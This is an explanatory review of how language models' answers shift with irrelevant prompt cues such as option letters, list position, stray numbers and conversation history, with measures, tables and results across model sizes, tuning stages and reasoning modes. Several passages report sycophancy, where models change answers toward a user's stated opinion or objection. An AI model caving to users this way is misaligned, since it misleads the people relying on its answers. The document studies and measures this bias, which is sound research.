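# How model scale and instruction tuning affect prompt-induced confidence biases in language models

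## Prompt-induced confidence biases and how they are measured

A language model predicts how a given text, the prompt, continues. A prompt-induced confidence bias is a shift in how strongly the model favours an answer, caused by a feature of the prompt that has no bearing on the truth. Such features, called *cues*, can include the letter beside an option, the option's place in a list or a stray number earlier in the text. Researchers disagree about whether these biases shrink as models grow and as developers train them further to act as assistants, and about what a smaller bias would show.

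The table shows one question with four options, then the same question with the options reordered, with new labels, and with an irrelevant number in front.

| Original | Reordered | New labels | Number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old was Mahatma Gandhi when he died? | How old was Mahatma Gandhi when he died? | How old was Mahatma Gandhi when he died? | The slot machine stopped on 64. How old was Mahatma Gandhi when he died? |
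| A. 64 | A. 78 | P. 64 | A. 64 |
| B. 72 | B. 64 | Q. 72 | B. 72 |
| C. 78 | C. 79 | R. 78 | C. 78 |
| D. 79 | D. 72 | S. 79 | D. 79 |

The slot machine example comes from *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026), which used nine candidate ages without letters. The right answer is 78 in every column, so a model that relied only on what it had learned about Gandhi would give 78 the same probability each time, but models often do not. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) moved every correct answer to the same position in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.2% when the correct answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D.

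### Label bias, position bias and anchoring

*Label bias* is a preference for an answer label, such as "A" or "yes", regardless of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measures it for "yes" and "no" by describing an action to the model and asking in one prompt whether the action was wrong and in another whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, so the paper defines yes/no bias as the sum of the probabilities of "yes" in the two prompts, minus one. A positive value indicates a bias toward "yes".

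*Position bias* is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*, distinguish primacy bias, which favours the first items, from recency bias, which favours the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the first option in an ordinary exam format is always labelled A, so moving the right answer around cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the label.

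Zheng and colleagues separated label bias from position bias with two changes. They shuffled the letters, so that B could appear beside any option in the list, and separately removed the letters and had the model choose among the contents. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, the standard deviation in accuracy between letters on MMLU was 5.5 percentage points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Most of that model's bias therefore came from the labels. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still showed a pronounced bias without letters, which suggests position bias. Many later studies don't separate the two. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels in alphabetical order throughout, so the position bias it reports also includes label bias.

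*Anchoring* is a shift of an estimate or answer towards a value or answer mentioned in the prompt. The classic anchor is a number from a slot machine. A sentence such as "I think the answer is B" can also be an anchor, and when it comes from the user, researchers usually call the shift sycophancy. Unlike the slot machine's number, an opinion could carry some information, but merely mentioning B could also affect the answer. To measure the effect of the mention alone, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, include a prompt that only notes that B is one of the listed options.

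A bias in this sense has a direction that an experimenter can name beforehand, such as towards A, towards the last option, or towards 64. Many changes in answers between prompts do not meet this definition. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports answers to six wordings of each question, the original and five paraphrases. On average, models gave two or more different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions. If the changes go in different directions on different questions, they are random variation. Sampling words at random adds to this variation, because the same prompt can then produce different answers on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this added part prediction noise.

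In the statistical model of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the random effects of items, wordings and repeated runs have a mean of zero, so averaging over a larger sample shrinks them. Averaging does not shrink the effect of a fixed design choice. A model's preference for the answer labeled "A" acts like a fixed choice, so it remains after averaging over a hundred paraphrases that keep the same option at A. Rotating the options removes it because each option then benefits equally. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a scoring method that shows each item in four rotations and sums each option's log-probabilities across them.

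The early evidence came from GPT-3. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the model a few solved examples followed by a new case, and found that reordering the examples alone could raise its accuracy on film-review sentiment from 54% to 93%. They traced the instability to the model's preferences for labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in the training text. In a topic-sorting task with equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Mina and colleagues later reran some of these tests on other models and attributed part of the apparent common-word effect to the order of the labels.

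Zhao and colleagues also replaced the review with the string "N/A", which contains no sentiment. With one set of examples, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They concluded that the biases mostly shift the model's output distribution in one direction. In one case, the model's probabilities separated positive from negative reviews well enough that raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 made it 94% accurate.

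### Reading a probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To measure confidence in a multiple-choice answer, researchers end the prompt at the point where the answer should come, typically after "Answer:", and read the scores of the letters. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. With z for a score:

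P(A) = exp z(A) ÷ [exp z(A) + exp z(B) + exp z(C) + exp z(D)]

The *odds* of C against A are P(C) divided by P(A), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The long denominator is the same for both letters and cancels, which leaves

log [P(C) ÷ P(A)] = z(C) − z(A)

Log-odds of zero mean that the model gives C and A equal probability. If C has probability 0.8 and A has 0.1, the odds of C over A are 8 and the log-odds are about 2.1. Each additional unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Changes in the probabilities of B and D don't affect the log-odds unless they change the ratio of C to A.

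The letter scores are useful only if the model would answer with a letter. Yao and colleagues checked this by letting each model continue writing. The written letter matched the top-scoring one in at least 98.5% of cases for all but two models, which had no assistant training and sometimes wrote no letter. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a model in which further training on a chemistry corpus cut the total probability of the four letters from 0.599 to 0.135, as the model became more likely to open with a sentence of prose. Softmax over the four letters still returns numbers that sum to one, but they then describe only a small part of what the model would write.

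For answers longer than one token, Owusu and Feldman average the log-probability over the tokens of each candidate age, so that longer strings are not at a disadvantage. They then apply the softmax to those averages, which gives probabilities relative to the nine ages on the list.

The probability a model assigns to an answer is distinct from the confidence it states in words. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" is generated text with its own token probabilities, and the stated figure and the probability of the answer need not change together when a cue appears. Neither number has to match how often the model is right, which is a separate property called calibration.

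### Margin and cue shift

Suppose a model favours 78 over 64. Its *margin* is the log-odds of 78 against 64 when the cue is absent. The *cue shift* is the change in those log-odds when the slot machine appears. By definition, then:

log-odds with the cue = margin + cue shift

A cue that pulls towards 64 has a negative cue shift. Suppose the shift is −0.5 and we count only the options 78 and 64. If the margin is 2, the log-odds fall to 1.5 and the probability of 78 drops from 0.88 to 0.82, so the answer stays the same. If the margin is 0.3, the log-odds fall to −0.2 and the probability drops from 0.57 to 0.45, so the answer changes. If the margin is 6, the probability drops only from 0.998 to 0.996, a change few experiments would detect.

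A *flip* is a change in the top answer caused by the cue. It happens when the cue shift exceeds the margin, although with four options, 64 may overtake 78 and still rank below 72. Yao and colleagues call the margin the "gap" and the cue shift, with its sign reversed, the "push". *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) similarly separates a truth margin from sensitivity to manipulation. Both approaches distinguish a model that shifts little towards the cue from one that shifts substantially but started with a large margin, whereas a count of changed answers treats them alike.

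Label bias fits the same sum, although there is no version of the question without any cue, since lettered options always have some letter. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior preference for the letter times a belief in the content beside it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(C) ÷ P(A)] = log [belief(78) ÷ belief(64)] + log [prior(C) ÷ prior(A)]

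The first term on the right corresponds to the margin and the second to the cue shift. The method estimates the prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and then divides it out for the remaining questions. It assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the options are reordered, which could be false.

Comparing cue shifts between language models takes some care because the models differ in *sharpness*. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the option probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. In the statistical model's main term, one number per language model multiplies both the appeal of each option and the preference for each position. Doubling that number doubles the margin and the position effect without changing the ranking of the options. Training that has this effect is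 called *sharpening*. A sharpened model can show larger cue shifts in log-odds without flipping more often. A model that does not flip may still lack a stable credence, meaning a degree of belief that does not shift because the model's own information supports it.

### The measures

Most measures of bias look only at the final answer. The simplest is the accuracy gap. A researcher places every right answer first, then second, and so on, and computes

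accuracy gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

Li and colleagues used this measure on MMLU. For direct answers without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B model and 3.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it cannot be negative, and chance alone will produce a small one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal test questions, gives a useful limiting case. If a model ignored what the options say, its accuracy with the right answer in a given slot would equal the rate at which it picks that slot, and the four accuracies would sum to one.

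The flip rate works question by question:

flip rate = questions that switch to the cued wrong option ÷ questions answered correctly without the cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call it the caving rate. Some definitions also count switches from a wrong answer, or switches to any other option, so rates from different papers are not always comparable. In conversations, a model may also change its answer just because it is asked twice. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation without the user's objection and subtract the rate at which answers still change. This correction can be large. In some of their arithmetic conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, changed as many as 26% of its answers with no objection.

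The relative standard deviation of per-class accuracy, or RSD, is a measure of label bias. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, group the test questions by their correct label, compute the accuracy in each group, and take

RSD = √[ (1/K) × Σ (accuracy for label k − overall accuracy)² ] ÷ overall accuracy

where K is the number of labels. It is zero when the model does equally well on all of them. Zheng and colleagues use a close relative, the standard deviation without the division.

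Three measures concern confidence. Reif and Schwartz's BiasScore compares the average predicted distribution with a uniform one:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ | average probability of label k − 1/K |

To compute BiasScore, Reif and Schwartz first average the model's probabilities within each correct label, so that a test with more "yes" questions does not make an unbiased model look biased. BiasScore and RSD can disagree. For example, a model could give "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question in a test where half the right answers are "yes". Its BiasScore would be 0.05, which is close to ideal. But it would answer "yes" every time, so its accuracy would be 100% on the "yes" questions and 0% on the "no" questions, and its RSD would be 1. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both measures, which disagreed in their experiments about the effect of assistant training.

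For anchoring, Owusu and Feldman compare the distribution over answers with and without the cue by total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ | P(answer with the cue) − P(answer without the cue) |

The sum runs over all candidate answers and gives the amount of probability that has moved, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. It does not measure where the probability went, so Owusu and Feldman checked the direction separately. In models without assistant training, at least 92% of the shifts went towards the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, only 50–64% of the shifts for low anchors did, so a good part of the distance measured in those cases was movement of some other kind. The third measure, which Gupta and colleagues call *susceptibility*, is how much the cue raises the probability of the option it names. As the worked example above shows, susceptibility will be small wherever the margin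 is large, even if the cue shift is not small.

Far more studies measure models' answers than their confidence. Reif and Schwartz raised this problem for label bias in 2024, noting that researchers mostly inferred the bias from accuracy. One reason is limited access to models' probabilities. Zheng and colleagues could read the probabilities of their open models, but GPT-3.5-turbo returned only text. Some commercial systems that Fei and colleagues tested listed only the twenty most likely tokens. The detailed evidence on margins and cue shifts therefore comes mainly from open models of modest size, often with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Evidence on the largest commercial models is mostly about which answers they gave.

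### Scale and the stages of training

*Scale* usually means the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. The models Li and colleagues compare range from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The count is a rough guide because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, developers of commercial models often don't disclose the number, and larger models have usually trained on more text as well.

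A *base model* has completed only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It is awkward to test because it continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly when the prompt was laid out as a chat. The models look resistant to cues in that format because they give few right answers for a cue to overturn, but in plain text they often followed cues. Instruction tuning can also influence a base model through its training text. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that Alibaba used instruction-tuned models to filter the Qwen2.5 base model's training text and to write some of it.

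*Instruction tuning* continues training the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now it predicts the tokens of those responses. Papers often call this stage supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. In Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, this stage uses about 939,000 examples.

*Preference training* uses judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict human raters' judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Many recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Post-training*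 covers all training after the base model. A released model with "Instruct" in its name has often had all of these stages as well as instruction tuning, so comparing it with its base model rarely isolates the effect of instruction tuning.

Public comparisons of models seldom vary only one factor. Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-5.2, for example, differ in developer, training text and post-training as well as size. Overlap between training and test data can also distort comparisons. Reif and Schwartz warn that the benchmark they used to measure bias supplied about a fifth of the examples in a collection on which Meta tuned the chat versions of Llama 2. Cleaner evidence comes from developers who publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. Of the five lineages that Yao and colleagues compare, only Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, both from the Allen Institute, include the intermediate stages.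 The other three have only a base model and a released one. The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, that Meta turned into its own Llama 3.1 assistant, but the two developers used different post-training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin find that Meta's version is less susceptible to cues, by 0.15 to 0.16 on the probability scale. Because the two models have the same size and pretraining, the difference has to come from post-training.

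## The view that larger and tuned models are less biased

On this view, cues mostly affect models that cannot yet do the task well. Mina and colleagues suspect that a more capable model responds to the relevant parts of a question and so depends less on the irrelevant ones. They count both more parameters and instruction tuning as sources of capability. A model that can answer a question scores the correct option so far above the others that a preference for the letter A rarely changes the outcome.

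Some early evidence came from opinion surveys. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) shuffled the letters and the positions of the answers independently, in 3,000 random arrangements. Both label bias and position bias tended to be smaller in larger models, but position bias shrank more, and label bias remained common at every size. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tested how the MMLU scores of the Llama 3 base models changed with the layout of the prompt. As Mina and colleagues summarize the results, the larger models were more robust, and post-training cannot explain that difference because these were base models.

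### Position bias across model sizes

The most detailed recent evidence for the view comes from the MMLU test by Li and colleagues, which used about 56,000 prompts for each model in each condition. In the direct conditions, the model answers immediately with a letter. In the chain-of-thought conditions, it writes out its reasoning first. Li and colleagues ran both versions with and without five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions for the right answer, in percentage points.

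| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
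| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (size undisclosed) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

When the models answer directly, the difference between the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and GPT-5.2 is even larger with examples than without. With examples, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the right answer moved from A to B, while the gap for GPT-5.2 was only 2.2 points. This may be partly due to the examples themselves, since Li and colleagues took them from an existing collection and note that the right answers in such examples may favour some letters. The examples also widened the gaps for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but made little difference to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2.

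Between the extremes, model size poorly predicts the gap in direct answers. Within the Qwen3 family, the gap rises from 6.6 points at 8 billion parameters to 12.1 at 235 billion. DeepSeek-V4 has more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2 and a gap five times as large. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap of less than one point with about 14,000 questions at each position. The mixture-of-experts design does not explain the Qwen3 result either, because Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, more than Qwen3-8B has in total.

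The trend is clearer when the models reason before answering. With reasoning and no examples, the gap in the Qwen3 family shrinks with each increase in model size, from 5.1 points to 2.7. Larger models may therefore be better at using reasoning to reduce the effect of option order, even where their immediate answers are no less biased.

Li and colleagues accessed all of these models through the developers' online services, and all of them had been post-trained. The comparison therefore cannot show how scale affects a base model.

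Results in other languages are less regular. Li and colleagues tested models on MMLU questions translated into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with 1,425 questions per language, and asked them to reason before answering. Averaged over the four languages, the gap was 18.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2 averaged 9.2, the same as Qwen3-8B, mainly because of a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in every other language, including English. Model size alone cannot explain a large gap in a single language. With samples of this size, chance would produce a gap of roughly two points, which is too small to explain these large gaps but enough to make small differences between the better models uninformative.

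Li and colleagues also gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the list. The gap, averaged over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, fell from 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 2.2 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-8B both averaged 4.1. Most models did best when the document came at the beginning or the end, whereas in the multiple-choice test they generally did best when the right answer came first.

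Other recent tests also suggest that bias generally declines with model size, again with exceptions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, ran nearly all of its multiple-choice sets three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. Smaller models' scores tended to vary more. But the scores of Grok 4, a large model from xAI, varied widely on one small set of questions, and repeated runs in a fixed order suggested that sampling alone did not cause this. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, some larger models show stronger position bias than smaller ones.

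The remaining position and label bias in some current models can be small. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presented scenarios about nuclear weapons with five possible responses in random order, and collected nearly 30,000 answers per model in its scenarios about escalation. A model without position or label bias would choose each place in the list 20% of the time. Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%. The Chinese models DeepSeek and ERNIE also stayed within about two points of 20% at every position. These deviations are statistically significant because the samples are so large, but they are far smaller than the biases of early models. The scenarios have no agreed right answer, so knowing the answer can't explain why the bias is small.

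### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Mina and colleagues tested the effect of tuning more directly by comparing five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Two of the base models are versions of BLOOM, an open multilingual model whose tuned counterpart is called BLOOMZ. Two are versions of FLOR, which its developers made by continuing BLOOM's pretraining to adapt it to other languages. The fifth is Mistral 7B.

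To test for primacy bias, Mina and colleagues used ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions split into easy and challenging parts. They presented each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and took the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. To keep a preference for the last option from affecting the result, they excluded the cases in which the model chose D and tested whether it chose A more often than B and C.

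Their measure of effect size, φ, is zero when the model chooses the three options equally often. By the convention they use, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.5 a large one. If B and C share the remaining answers equally, a φ of 1.15 means the model chooses A about 88% of the time, and a φ of 0.15 means about 40%. The table shows φ and accuracy for the easy four-option questions, where guessing would give 25% accuracy.

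| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | φ for primacy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B | 28% → 66% | 1.15 → 0.15 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 32% → 80% | 1.04 → 0.09 |
| FLOR 1.3B | 28% → 28% | 1.03 → 1.10 |
| FLOR 6.3B | 35% → 35% | 0.98 → 1.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% → 88% | 0.14 → 0.04 |

Tuning nearly removed BLOOM's primacy bias and more than doubled its accuracy, but it did neither for FLOR. Mina and colleagues cite FLOR as a case in which tuning reduced the bias without raising accuracy, but their figures show a slight increase in φ. Size made much less difference than tuning. Increasing base BLOOM from 1.7 to 7.1 billion parameters lowered its φ only from 1.15 to 1.04.

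The base versions of BLOOM and FLOR answer only slightly better than chance and choose A most of the time. With such small margins, almost any preference for a letter or position is enough to decide the answer. BLOOMZ could therefore have lost its bias because its preference for A weakened, because its margins grew, or both, and φ can't distinguish these. Results on the challenging questions give some support to the idea that margins matter. Every model that answered well above chance had a somewhat larger φ on these questions than on the easy ones. For base Mistral, φ was 0.14 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the challenging ones.

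Mina and colleagues also measured majority-class bias, a preference for the label that appears most often among the solved examples in the prompt. They gave the models four film reviews labeled positive or negative, always with more of one label than the other, and then a new review to classify. They quantified the association between the majority label and the answer with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

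| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | V for majority class, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B | 78% → 67% | 0.23 → 0.53 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 79% → 72% | 0.31 → 0.44 |
| FLOR 1.3B | 66% → 72% | 0.46 → 0.39 |
| FLOR 6.3B | 69% → 78% | 0.41 → 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% → 93% | 0.11 → 0.02 |

For majority-label bias, the results for BLOOM and FLOR are reversed. The tuning that nearly removed BLOOM's preference for the first option made it much more dependent on the majority label, and its accuracy fell. FLOR became less dependent on the majority label, and its accuracy rose. Size did not help consistently either, since the larger base BLOOM had a stronger majority-label bias than the smaller one. Mina and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the instruction-tuning data.

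In both tables, bias generally falls where accuracy rises. But when Mina and colleagues added a third label, "neutral", tuned Mistral was slightly less accurate than the base model but still less biased. Even so, the pattern fits a narrower version of the view, in which tuning reduces bias on the tasks it teaches the model to do better. It gives little reason to expect instruction tuning in itself to make a model resistant to cues.

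Tuning can also replace one bias with another. *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese set of questions about social stereotypes, spreads the right answers equally across three positions. One base model, LLMJP, chose the first option 73.4% of the time, while its tuned version chose the first 0.3% of the time and the third 78.8%. Tuning raised SWL2's share of first choices from 48.3% to 62.8% at 13 billion parameters but lowered it from 41.1% to 36.7% at 70 billion. The 70-billion version was closer to an even split both before and after tuning, which fits the claim about size better than the claim about tuning.

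### Anchoring and conversation history

Studies of anchoring cover more models but have fewer matched pairs. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases from human psychology, including anchoring and framing (when the wording of equivalent facts affects a choice). They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, then varied the details to produce 27,500 prompts per model. In their example of anchoring, a person reads that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates last year, then asks how many people live in the state. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands would be biased, because the population is over 20 million.

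Knipper and colleagues give each model a resistance score, the share of its responses that do not match the biased answer. Averaged over all eight biases, the Qwen2.5 family's score rises from 0.43 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.69 at 32 billion and is still 0.69 at 72 billion. They also find that gains diminish beyond 32 billion parameters across all the models tested.

For anchoring alone, the Qwen2.5 family's resistance score barely changes up to 7 billion parameters, where it is 0.58, then rises to 0.76 at 72 billion. Scores track size less consistently in other families. Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.64, above Llama-3.1-8B at 0.54 and close to Llama-3.1-70B at 0.66. Google's Gemma 3 scores 0.65 at 1 billion parameters and 0.61 at 12 billion. The scoring may overstate the smallest models' resistance because it also counts responses unrelated to the question as resistant, so a model that fails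 to understand a scenario can score as well as one that reasons past the anchor.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of anchor. In 40 questions, an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result, comes before an unrelated question, such as how much a pelican weighs. In another 60, the model first has to say whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then give its own estimate. The number in such a comparison may be relevant, since a person who asks about 2,500 fjords may have a reason for choosing that figure.

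Huang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question in each condition. They counted a question as anchored if the difference between conditions was statistically significant and exceeded a set size. For irrelevant numbers, the average answer had to change by more than 20%. For comparisons, the median estimate had to move by more than 40% of the distance between a high and a low anchor. The table shows the share of anchored questions for some of their models.

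| Model | Irrelevant number | Higher-or-lower comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 5.0% | 33.3% |

The decline is steep for irrelevant numbers and slight for comparisons. GPT-4o does barely better than Llama-3.1-8B on comparisons, but irrelevant numbers affect it less than half as often. One explanation is that better models learn to recognize when a number is unrelated to the question, such as a slot machine result in a question about pelicans, whereas the number in a comparison could be relevant. The figures for the smallest models may also be too high. Huang and colleagues measure changes between pairs of sampled answers, so a model whose estimates vary widely between runs can pass the 20% threshold partly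 by chance.

Earlier verdicts in a conversation can also influence a model. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models judge code, forum comments and meals with "yes" or "no". Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most frequent verdict after earlier judgments differed from its most frequent verdict in a fresh conversation.

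Temkit expresses the average effect on each model in standard deviations. The effect was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and 0.17 for GPT-5.2. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 0.22 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.17 for Opus 4.6, differences within the margin of error. Among Google's, it was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.27) than for the smaller Flash (0.18), but usage limits cut the Gemini runs to 990 and 1,470 calls, compared with 8,190 for most other models. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B (0.32) and Qwen3.5 4B (0.08), differed by more than the largest and smallest models of any one company. The effect was more than twice as large on the items where a model's verdict was most uncertain in a fresh conversation, as one would expect where margins are small.

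These numbers are weaker evidence about cue-following than they appear. Temkit interprets the negative average score as movement towards the verdict that dominates the conversation, but under the paper's formula a negative score means movement away from it. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a higher probability after histories of mostly "no" as well as mostly "yes". The safer conclusion is that earlier judgments of any kind produced a smaller net change in some of the larger models.

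### Reasoning before the answer

Developers now train many models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some of these *reasoning models* have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. If cues mainly affect quick answers, reasoning should weaken their effect. Psychologists have proposed that deliberation corrects intuitive errors in people in a similar way.

Position bias gives the strongest support for this. In Li and colleagues' test without examples, asking Qwen3-235B to think step by step reduced its gap from 12.1 points to 2.7, and the gap of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 15.3 to 5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased by position in thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4 showed little bias when it reasoned step by step, and its accuracy was lower in thinking mode, which Li and colleagues attribute to overthinking simple questions. GPT-5.2 is an exception. Its gap was 3.6 points with or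 without step-by-step reasoning, rising to 8.1 when the prompt also included five worked examples.

The general improvement may arise because the model usually names the right option in its reasoning before it has to write a letter. It then only needs to match a letter to that answer, so its margin is large even if it would have been unsure when it first read the question. For the search through documents, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in thinking mode. In 38.4% of them, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant one.

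An anchor is a different problem because the model may use it in its reasoning. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in simulated price negotiations between two models over items from an online marketplace. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored each deal by the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays the highest price the study treats as acceptable. A loss of 0.40 on this scale corresponds to 28% of the distance between the two sides' target prices.

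| Buyer | Utility lost to a high opening price | Utility lost when warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ is a reasoning model that Alibaba developed from Qwen2.5, so these two models are the cleaner comparison. QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only after a warning that the seller would use the tactic. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller was aiming for $2,550 and the buyer for $1,530. After a warning, GPT-4o agreed to $2,400, while o1 held out for $1,950. A buyer can infer something about what the seller wants from an opening price, so it isn't a pure cue like the slot machine. A smaller loss could come from better bargaining as well as from less anchoring, and both reasoning models also got better prices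 without the high opening offer.

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning helps only partly. Their two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring, but DeepSeek-R1 was no better than GPT-4o on irrelevant numbers (see the table above). The models also differ in much more than reasoning. Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking these models to think carefully before answering slightly increased the overall share of anchored questions in both. They then had each model set out a standard for its answer before giving an estimate. For Llama, this cut anchoring in the comparisons from 38.3% to 19.0% but raised it for irrelevant numbers from 29.0% to 33.3%. For Qwen, anchoring fell from 43.3% to 34.5% in the comparisons but rose from 35.0% to 50.0% for irrelevant numbers.

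Knipper and colleagues' scores also suggest that the benefit of reasoning training depends on the bias. QwQ-32B resisted framing far more often than Qwen2.5-32B (0.82 versus 0.60), but the gap was smaller for anchoring (0.78 versus 0.72). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.62 on anchoring, slightly below Llama-3.3-70B's 0.65.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the clearest negative result. The study compares reasoning and ordinary versions of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are each tested with thinking on and off, while the DeepSeek and Alibaba comparisons each use two related models. Each decision has a neutral version and a version with a biasing feature, such as a number that could act as an anchor. The models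 answer on a 7- or 11-step scale, and the bias score is the change in the average answer between the two versions, as a share of the scale's length.

The reasoning versions were not less biased in any of the four families. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher for them, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. This doesn't establish that reasoning increases bias, but it is consistent with only a very small average reduction. Anchoring moved answers towards the anchor number in all seven models, by an average of 0.163, or about one and a half steps on the longer scale. For most of the other biases, answers moved in the opposite direction from how people's answers typically move.

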